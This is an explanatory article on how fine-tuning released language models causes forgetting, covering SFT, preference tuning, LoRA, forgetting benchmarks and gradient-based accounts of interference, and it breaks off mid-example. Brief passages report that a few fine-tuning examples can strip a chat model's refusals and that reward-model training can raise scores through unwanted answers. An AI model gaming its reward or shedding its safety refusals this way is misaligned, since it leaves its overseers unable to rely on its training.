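# Frozen checkpoints and fine-tuned models: why customising a released language model can weaken what it could already do

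## Checkpoints, weights and the ways to change a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its outputs depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, learned during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights. Companies and research institutes train and release these models, and other people then adapt them to their own purposes. Some leave the weights unchanged and adapt the model mainly by writing instructions for it. Others fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on their own data and so change the weights. Fine-tuning often makes a model better at the task the data represent, but it can also make the model worse at things it did well before. Researchers call this forgetting.

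Suppose a law firm wants an assistant for reviewing contracts and has a few thousand old contracts with its lawyers' comments in the margins. It could use a released model unchanged, with a prompt containing the house rules and some annotated clauses as examples. Or it could train the model on the whole archive, which may well make the model's comments more like the lawyers' own. But the model uses the same weights to write Spanish, do arithmetic on a payment schedule and flag unclear clauses, and the archive may contain little that would preserve these abilities.

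### Next-token prediction and the base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Training uses the same prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, added up over the text. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. An optimiser works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on the next batch of text.

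Pretraining is this procedure applied to a very large body of general text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents a fairly small recent case from start to finish: a model with 16 billion weights, pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Asked for the capital of France, it may produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. In a real example, Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Both responses included the fact,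 but only Tülu 3's was one that a user would accept as an answer.

### From base model to chat model

The further training that turns a base model into a chat model is called post-training. It uses three main methods, and a firm that customises a model later can choose from the same three.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

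L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, except that trainers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that only the answer counts. For the law firm, x is a clause and y is the lawyer's comment on it. No term in the formula refers to anything else the model could do before, so old abilities survive only if the weight changes happen not to disturb them or the trainer takes some extra measure.

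Preference tuning suits tasks where nobody can write down the one right answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trainers collect these judgements and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, training can raise the scores by producing answers that nobody would like. Trainers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

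A small example shows what KL divergence measures. Suppose the text so far is "This clause is" and only three tokens can follow. The parent model, meaning the checkpoint from which a fine-tuning run starts, gives "valid" a probability of 0.6, "void" 0.3 and "unclear" 0.1. After fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. For each token, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the three results using the new probabilities as weights:

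0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.230 − 0.104 − 0.035 ≈ 0.09

Two identical models would score zero. The measure also has a direction, because its value depends on which model's probabilities supply the weights. Using the parent's probabilities instead of the fine-tuned model's gives about 0.10 here, which is hardly different. But if fine-tuning had left "valid" at 0.6, raised "void" to 0.399 and cut "unclear" to 0.001, the result would be 0.11 with the fine-tuned model's weights and 0.37 with the parent's. With the fine-tuned model's weights, an answer that the parent sometimes gave and the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving counts for very little, and forgetting consists of such losses.

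RLHF uses the first direction. In words, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is normally an unchanged copy of the starting checkpoint and β is a number that the trainer picks. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, and a small β leaves more room to chase reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, rises by more than that of the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two, both probabilities can fall during DPO. Lambert points out that they often do, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability must go to other answers, which the training data may not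 contain at all.

Reward training scores a model's answers by fixed rules rather than by preference. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes the post-training of the open OLMo models, defines it as reinforcement learning in which a deterministic, rule-based verifier replaces the learned reward model. The verifier might compare a final number with the known solution of a mathematics problem, or test whether an answer obeys a formatting rule in the prompt. For one such stage, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step. Their method, group relative policy optimisation, compares the answers to each prompt with one another and makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

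These methods also differ in where the training answers come from. Training is on-policy when the current version of the model produces them, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. SFT on the lawyers' comments is off-policy, reward training is on-policy or nearly so, and DPO can be either. Liu and colleagues used off-policy pairs, each contrasting an answer from a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model with one from a Qwen3 model about fifty times smaller. Lambert warns that writers on preference tuning use "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

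Developers usually apply several of these methods in turn. Instella-MoE went through SFT on about 2.9 million examples, DPO on 150,000 pairs and reward training on 29,800 prompts, and a final stage merged the results. The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, includes Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO.

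### What counts as a frozen checkpoint

A frozen checkpoint is one whose weights the user does not or cannot change while using the model. People often confuse being frozen with other properties of a model.

A closed model is one whose weights the maker has not published. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 as examples, and contrast them with open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, whose weights anyone can download. A closed model need not stay frozen, since some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models on the company's servers. An open-weight model can also be used as a frozen checkpoint, if the firm that downloads it chooses not to train it.

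A snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model that stays the same for as long as the host offers it. The host can still withdraw it. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. Hosts also offer model names that don't refer to a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. Someone using that name may therefore get a different model from one month to the next without changing any weights. Users who download the weights can check exactly which version they have. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that uses many open checkpoints, records a hash for each, a code that identifies one exact version of the files.

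A prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Most chat models accept a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Lambert's example tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. When that instruction is deleted, the model stops answering that way. If the law firm writes ten pages of house rules into the system prompt, its assistant may behave very differently from the public version of the same model, but it still runs on a frozen checkpoint.

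### Training a small correction

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and its result is a new checkpoint as large as the old one. The most common cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, that multiply the signals passing through the network. LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it:

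new matrix = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins exactly at the parent model.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. A square matrix of that size holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while the correction holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one 256th as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, which shrank the file they saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the one copy of GPT-3 they share, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full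 copies.

The LoRA literature describes W as frozen because training does not change it. But the customised model computes with W + BA, so LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, and the model's output is no longer that of the frozen checkpoint. Even a small correction may have a large effect, because BA acts on every input that passes through the matrix, whether that input is a contract clause or a question in Spanish. A user who has kept the correction in a separate file can easily remove it to recover the parent model.

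### Two readings of "base capabilities"

People who worry about fine-tuning often say that it damages a model's base capabilities. "Base capabilities" can mean what the pretrained base model could do, or what the released model could do before a user fine-tuned it. These differ for a chat model because its maker has already fine-tuned the base model. So even a frozen chat model, whose weights the user has left unchanged, is a fine-tuned model.

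Some evidence supports the first reading. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) spent about 47 days training the base version of their 32-billion-weight model and about 9 days post-training it. Lambert argues that the base model sets most of what a finished model can achieve, and that post-training mainly draws out this potential. He adds that this view fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy kind now common at the leading companies. But the base model had also seen instruction data and worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added in the later part of its training to prepare it for post-training.

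A model can also lose abilities while its makers are still developing it, and they then have to restore them. After the main pretraining of Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues trained it further to handle long documents. They mixed in material meant to preserve general skills, a precaution known as replay. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell from 77.1 to 62.8. At least 14 problems in every 100 therefore went from right to wrong, and engineers call each such case a regression. Another round of training, heavy on mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5, but the score on RULER, a test of long-document skills, fell from 83.9 to 79.4. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones).

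In the same project, preference tuning with DPO at first left the model less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it had started from, a kind of loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Instella-MoE sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, and the cause here seems to have been a mechanism left on from pretraining that kept redistributing the work among them. During DPO, the top-ranked sub-network changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on and 5% with it off. Once Liu and colleagues switched it off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

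What counts as damage depends on which reading one adopts. From one base model, Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers briefly, and a set of research models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Suppose the law firm fine-tunes Olmo 3 Instruct and the result no longer keeps to a requested format. That is forgetting relative to Olmo 3 Instruct, but it may not count as a loss relative to the base model, which was never very good at following such requests. If the maker's own post-training had already weakened a skill, though, a comparison with the base model will make that loss look like the firm's doing.

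Outsiders cannot always compare a model with its base model, because some makers release only the finished version, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B. For someone deciding whether to fine-tune a released model, the parent is the more useful standard. The general capabilities the law firm could lose are whatever its chosen model can do outside contract review when the firm downloads it.

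## Which abilities get worse after fine-tuning

If the law firm fine-tunes its model on the annotated contracts, a lawyer might complain that the new assistant is worse than the old one. She might mean that it gets a rule of contract law wrong that the parent model stated correctly, answers Spanish questions in English, or writes one line where the parent wrote a paragraph. Any of these can count as forgetting, but they call for different remedies, and the one-line answers may not be a fault.

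### What counts as forgetting

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the parent model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. Researchers long treated forgetting as a drop in accuracy on an earlier task, which made sense for a neural network with one job, such as labelling photographs. *CapTrack* uses a broader definition because people use a chat model for many jobs and care about how it answers as well as whether it is right.

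When users complain that a fine-tuned model has lost an ability, there are four possible explanations. Training may have erased the knowledge, so that no prompt can recover it. The ability may still be in the weights, although ordinary prompts no longer trigger it. The model's default behaviour may have changed, so that it writes less or refuses more unless the prompt tells it otherwise. Or the user may have wanted the change and accepted its side effects, in which case it does not count as forgetting because it did no harm.

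It is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model's short answers reflect a change in style or a loss of ability. The firm's lawyers write marginal comments of ten or fifteen words, so a model trained on them will probably write short comments too, as the firm wants. If the same model uses only ten words to explain an indemnity clause to a client, its default has changed for the worse, though adding "explain in detail" to the prompt may be enough to fix it. If the longer answer then leaves out an exception that the parent model used to mention, the change goes beyond style. In Thede and colleagues' tests, length and content fell together. After SFT, Llama models scored 35.8% lower on verbosity and 14.1% lower on coverage, which measures how much of the relevant information an answer contains.

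Refusals raise a similar problem. One CapTrack test gives the model a task that lacks necessary information and records whether it attempts an answer. After SFT, the score fell by 17.5% for Llama models and 54.9% for Gemma models because they refused more often. Thede and colleagues count this as forgetting, though they acknowledge that some of the drift they measure is a trade-off that depends on the application. A lawyer might well prefer a model that declines to interpret a clause without seeing the contract's definitions, but she would be less happy if it also declined every request that was merely brief. The figures measure how much a model has changed from its parent, and the user still has to decide which changes did harm.

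### Drift across many abilities

CapTrack is the broadest attempt so far to measure such drift. Thede and colleagues took 28 existing benchmarks, adapted some of them and sorted them all into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when the prompt is ideal, including factual knowledge, reasoning and work in several languages. WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers, how much it includes and how it lays the answer out. HOW covers following instructions, such as keeping to an output format, calling software tools, citing sources and staying consistent over several turns of a conversation.

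Thede and colleagues applied these tests to seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 4 billion and 80 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on legal and on medical data, using 60,000 examples for SFT and 126,000 for DPO. At least half of each set was general material. All results are relative changes from the released model, so a fall in score from 80 to 70 is a loss of 12.5%. Other language models graded 14 of the 52 measures, and the relative changes typically varied by only about one percentage point across the ten graders they compared.

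A firm should test a fine-tuned model widely, because a large loss may not show up on well-known benchmarks. When an 80-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A firm with Spanish-speaking clients that ran only the first two tests would not discover this loss until a client wrote in Spanish, and the loss could matter more to the firm than anything the model had gained.

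The training method made a large difference. SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.66% across the tests, while DPO lowered them by 2.43%. The two methods had used different data, so Thede and colleagues repeated DPO under matched conditions, and the average loss was still only 2.71%. DPO also reversed some of the loss when it followed SFT. For example, Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the parent's after SFT and 1.7% below it after both stages. In a smaller test on medium-sized legal models, reward training caused about as little average loss as DPO, although some models lost more in the HOW group.

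The averages in this comparison combine very different things, so part of SFT's 12.66% presumably consists of shorter answers and fewer bullet points, which some users would welcome. The averages also leave out what the model learned. A method that changes a model less may teach it less, and Thede and colleagues found such a trade-off when they restrained SFT by merging models or using LoRA.

The families behaved differently. For SFT, averaged over the sizes in each family, the changes in default behaviour and instruction following were:

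| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Qwen looks like the safe choice for preserving knowledge and skills, where scores fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma. Its mathematics and coding also stayed stable. On languages, Gemma lost almost nothing, while Llama lost up to 29.4% and Qwen's scores also fell. Llama's scores on tests of multi-turn conversation dropped by 16.6%. All three families kept their ability to work with long documents. A firm that needs Spanish might therefore choose a different base model from one that needs payment schedules checked. Since Thede and colleagues used one fixed training configuration, some of the difference between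 families may reflect how well that configuration suited each of them.

Small and medium models lost more on some measures, including mathematics and citation accuracy, but model size had no consistent effect across the tests. The subject of the training data didn't explain the losses either. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal examples with the same quantity of general ones from the Tülu 3 collection, some abilities suffered less and others more. For instance, answers covered more of the relevant information, but refusals of unsafe requests weakened further. So the law firm can't expect to avoid forgetting just by adding general chat data to the contracts it trains on.

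### Counting the answers that changed

Even within one benchmark, an average score can hide losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare a model's answers to each question before and after post-training, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as "backward transfer".

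Take an invented test of 100 questions with four options each:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 50 | 10 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 28 |

The score rises from 60 to 62, so the average shows only a small improvement. But the fine-tuned model gets ten questions wrong that the parent answered correctly. If one of them concerns the limitation period for a claim, that error matters more than the two-point gain.

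Some of those ten may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so 40 wrong answers before fine-tuning imply about 13 lucky ones. They then multiply by the share of questions that the fine-tuned model gets wrong:

forgetting expected by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

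In the example, this is 0.40/3 × 0.38 ≈ 0.05. Subtracting it from the observed 0.10 leaves forgetting on about 5 questions in 100. The same calculation reduces the 12 gains to about 7.

The correction is rough because it assumes that a lucky answer is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong the next time. If the model makes fresh guesses on the same questions after training, about three quarters of its 13 lucky answers will turn wrong. That is about 10 questions, which would account for the entire observed loss. If the model tends to repeat its old guesses, fewer answers will change. The corrected figure is better than the raw count, but it is still too rough for a difference of two or three points to mean much.

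Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a starting checkpoint and a further-trained version of it, on 12 public benchmarks. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%. Most of the forgetting they found was low to moderate. After instruction tuning, models mainly forgot cultural and general knowledge, while their mathematics improved. Training a base model on worked reasoning produced similar losses and larger gains. Adding a small amount of reasoning data to an instruction-tuned model changed little in either direction. Large amounts had mixed effects. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, whereas the more narrowly trained OpenCodeReasoner models showed high forgetting throughout.

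"Low to moderate" is milder than many earlier studies suggested, but not negligible. At 15%, in every 100 questions, the new model would get 15 wrong that the old one had answered correctly.

Some of the forgetting affected the form of the answer. OpenCodeReasoner models sometimes gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option, and some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs. A strict marking program would count these answers as lost knowledge, even though they were right, so Harmon and colleagues used another language model as a judge. The lost formatting is still a fault for users, especially if other software has to read the output, but it is a failure to follow instructions, and more facts in the training data would not repair it.

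These results sound more reassuring than CapTrack's, but the percentages measure different things. Harmon and colleagues report a share of questions, while CapTrack reports relative changes in scores, many of which concern style or procedure. Harmon and colleagues also mostly examined released models, whose makers had good reason to adjust the training until the results were good, and often compared them with base models, which are hard to prompt. That may also be why larger models usually forgot less in their study but did not consistently do so in CapTrack, where every model received the same training. The law firm's project is closer to the CapTrack experiments because it starts from an instruction-tuned model and uses a specialised dataset.

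### Whether a lost ability is gone or hidden

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge in its weights. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure also counts knowledge as lost when the prompt has failed to bring it out. A better prompt or a little further training might restore a hidden ability, while an erased one has to be taught again or recovered from the parent model.

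Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave an influential account of hidden abilities in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, published in 2024. On their account, a language model in effect infers from the prompt which task it faces and then performs that task. Fine-tuning skews the inference towards the tasks in the training data and may leave the other abilities untouched. In simplified form,

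P(correct answer) ≈ P(model treats the prompt as the right task) × P(correct answer, given the right task)

Suppose the firm's parent model treats a request to add up a payment schedule as arithmetic 95% of the time and gets 90% of those sums right, so it succeeds on about 86% of requests. After fine-tuning, it treats the request as arithmetic only 20% of the time and otherwise writes a comment on the clause. Its success rate falls to 18%, though it is as good at arithmetic as before. If fine-tuning weakens abilities in this way, a prompt that looks less like the training examples should bring them back. Kotha and colleagues found that it did, according to *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026).

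Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, thought that this hypothesis still lacked direct evidence from large models working on natural language. They trained several models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on a series of tasks and then tested them again on the earlier ones. In one example, a model that should have judged whether one sentence follows from another instead performed a topic-sorting task it had learned later, answering "Health and Wellness".

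For each task, Sun and colleagues sampled 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training but now got wrong. They then searched automatically for a string of meaningless text that would bring back the correct answer when added to the original instruction. The search succeeded for over 90% of the questions, and in some cases for all of them. Since the search had not changed the weights, they concluded that the abilities were still there.

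The test does not fully support the conclusion. The search ran separately for each question, and it targeted either the correct answer or the first fifth of an explanation leading to it. Many of the tasks also had only a few possible answers. A search that targets the word "entailment" might make a model produce it whether or not the model can still judge if one sentence follows from another. The searches that targeted only the start of an explanation are more convincing, because the model had to complete the reasoning. It would help to know how often the same search succeeds on questions the model could never answer. A law firm also could not use the method, because it would need a correct answer or explanation before it could find the right suffix.

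In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it continue. Performance recovered gradually as they supplied more. On one task, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 needed the first 40% of the explanation to return to its old level, and a Qwen2 model with half a billion weights needed 80%. However, they found that only the first 20% reliably avoided giving away information needed for the answer, and with that much, performance recovered only partly. This supports the view that some of the ability survived and the hint supplied the rest.

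Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, looked for hidden abilities by briefly retraining a model. They first trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, so that they could control which facts it had seen, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, which seems too fast for so many facts to have disappeared. They next retrained the model on questions about half of the old data and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have failed. It scored nearly 100% early in the new training and 96% at the end. They called the loss "spurious forgetting". They also found that after ten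 examples had removed a chat model's refusals, ten examples of refusals could restore them.

Earlier evidence was mixed, however. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on instructions for ten passes through the data. At each stage, they briefly trained a copy on web text like that used in pretraining. On tests of knowledge, copies from the early stages recovered to the base model's level or above, while those from later stages improved but stayed clearly below it. Fine-tuning can therefore hide abilities at first and cause real losses later in the same run.

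In experiments from 2026, O'Neill and colleagues taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. When they repeated a single sentence to teach each fact, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. Learning a fact had raised the log probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it. Even for facts on which the final model failed every question, a median of 69% of that increase remained. About two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The model seems to have kept traces of the old facts, but newer ones interfered with recalling them.

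A trace of a fact doesn't necessarily let a user recover it, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not show that the facts were recoverable. Fine-tuning also damaged more than access to the facts. Even with varied training examples, which preserved earlier facts much better, average accuracy on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, restored old facts by editing a model's weights. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts about invented people and tracked its recall of real facts it had learned earlier. Recall collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the old ones never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and then slowly declined. The researchers then calculated how fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix and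 subtracted the single direction that accounted for most of the change. This largely removed the collapse but not the slow decline, while subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. When the new facts were about real products, recall did not recover during training, but the edit still restored most of the old facts. This is better evidence that the old facts remained in the model than finding a prompt that retrieves them, because the edit did not contain the answers. However, the study tested only one small model and only its recall of facts.

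Some losses may be unavoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models pretrained on a great deal of text may be unable to store new information without overwriting old information. In *HyperRepair*, however, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised fine-tuned models to 93.4% of their base models' average general score by adding a small corrective network. That network had been trained on other general examples, so it may have supplied some of the ability itself.

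The experiment closest to the firm's worry about Spanish is by Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French almost at once, well before the hundredth training step. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its internal representations of French sentences with those of the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. These stayed distinct until about the hundredth step and then grew alike, a sign that the model was losing the ability to process the sentences' meaning. The same two stages of forgetting appeared with English and Turkish, which have much less structure in common, but in tests on larger code models the stages were separate only in some cases. The researchers also put French back into the training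 at different points. The model recovered its French immediately if they did this before the representations had degraded, but relearned it much less readily if they did it afterwards.

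## How training on new text disturbs old abilities

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a model on English text stopped it from writing French within a hundred steps, even though nothing in the text discouraged French. This can happen because most weights in a neural network take part in many computations rather than serving a single language or skill. A change that improves one kind of output will therefore usually alter others.

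The SFT loss has no term for these side effects. If raising a weight makes the law firm's English comments more probable but spoils the model's Spanish verb endings, the optimiser will still raise that weight, unless the trainer uses replay or another safeguard.

Psychologists encountered this problem long before large language models existed. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, and then the 17 sums that add 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new sums, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after fifteen. People forget old word pairs gradually when they learn new ones, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt forgetting catastrophic interference. They blamed the shared weights,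 which also allow a network to generalise. Later researchers reduced the forgetting by having each input activate fewer of the network's units, but French notes that these networks generalised less well.

### The effect of one training step

Calculus can show when a training step harms old abilities. Let L_old be the loss on the old abilities and L_new the loss on the new data. Their gradients, g_old and g_new, are lists with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each step subtracts η × g_new from the weights, where η is the step size, or learning rate.

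To estimate the old loss after the step, use its slope and curvature at the starting point (a second-order Taylor expansion):

change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. If it is positive, the step lowers both losses, as might happen when training on contracts also helps the model read insurance policies, but if it is negative, the old loss rises. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the old loss, and the term containing it measures how steeply that loss curves upwards in the direction of the step.

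Pretraining lowers the old loss until its slope is close to zero. At that point g_old nearly vanishes, and so does the first term, which leaves the curvature term to determine the damage. The model is then like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where any push moves it uphill and the shape of the sides determines how far up it goes. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the same reasoning to a whole fine-tuning run:

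forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction moved)

The damage is proportional to the square of the distance the weights move and to the curvature in the direction they move. Moving twice as far therefore does four times the damage, and so does moving the same distance in a direction with four times the curvature, while a hundred times the curvature does a hundred times the damage.

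However, the slope is close to zero only for the pretraining mixture as a whole. The separate slopes for English and Spanish may be far from zero, as long as they cancel out. The first step on English contracts can therefore improve the model's English and worsen its Spanish, even though the average over all the old text hardly changes.

The size of g_new matters too. It tends to be large when the model's predictions are far from the training answers. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved, under some smoothness assumptions, that a single step cannot raise the old loss by more than

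C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the loss on the current batch of new data and the constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the network. This is an upper limit, so a step on difficult text may do no harm at all. But the limit is highest early in fine-tuning, when the new material is still unfamiliar to the model.

### Two ways to fit the same data

An example with just two weights, a and b, shows why the choice of direction matters:

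L_old = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

L_new = ½(a + b − 1)²

Training starts with the weights a and b both at 0, where the old loss is at its minimum. The old loss curves a hundred times more sharply along a than along b. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 solves the new task perfectly.

The gradient of the new loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until it reaches (0.5, 0.5). The old loss there is ½(2.5 + 0.025) ≈ 1.26, nearly all of it due to a. But training could have barely changed a and raised b instead. The table compares some possible stopping points.

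| Weights (a, b) | New loss | Old loss | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25), halfway | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5), where gradient descent ends | 0 | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| (0.0099, 0.9901), the least harmful solution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The last two points solve the new task equally well, but one does about 25 times as much damage. The less harmful one is also farther from the start, so keeping the weights as close as possible to their old values is not always the best protection. Gradient descent doesn't find it because the new loss contains no information about which weight is safer to change. Stopping halfway gives three quarters of the improvement with a quarter of the damage.

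Taking smaller steps here spreads the damage out but does not reduce the total. With η = 0.5, training reaches (0.5, 0.5) in a single step. With η = 0.1, it takes many steps along the same line to the same point. The first of these small steps raises the old loss by 0.05, all from the curvature term. The second raises it by another 0.11, of which 0.08 comes from the first term of the formula, because the weights have left the bottom of the valley and the old loss now has a slope.

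A large model can also fit the new data equally well in different ways, some of which damage its old abilities more than others. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on facts about invented writers. Ordinary SFT raised its accuracy on questions about the writers from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. When they took smaller steps on batches with a high loss, accuracy reached 83.3% and the average general score rose by 0.1 points. With Llama 3 8B, the average general score fell by 9.0 points under ordinary SFT and by 1.2 under the adjusted version, which learned slightly more.

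The step size (learning rate) does affect where training ends up in these models, unlike in the two-weight example. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned each of four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates and compared the resulting versions once they fitted the new data equally well. The versions trained at higher rates had lower general scores, and their internal representations differed more from the parent's.

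To find out why, they examined the first hundred steps for one of the models. As steps got longer, drift grew roughly in proportion, but the extra reduction in loss on the new text shrank, so large steps caused more drift for the same amount of learning. In the two-weight example, the next step undoes one that goes too far, because both lie on the same line. A large network has many more directions in which drift can build up, which may be why its larger steps leave lasting damage.

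### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning sometimes damages an ability even though it leaves the weights specific to that ability unchanged. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how this can happen in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They divided a network into a pretrained part, which turns an image into useful measurements called features, and a new final layer, called the head, which turns the features into an answer. A trainer can fit the head alone or fine-tune the whole network.

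In a small version of the problem, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained part computes the feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number v, which starts at zero. The right answer is always 20x₁ + 20x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training example.

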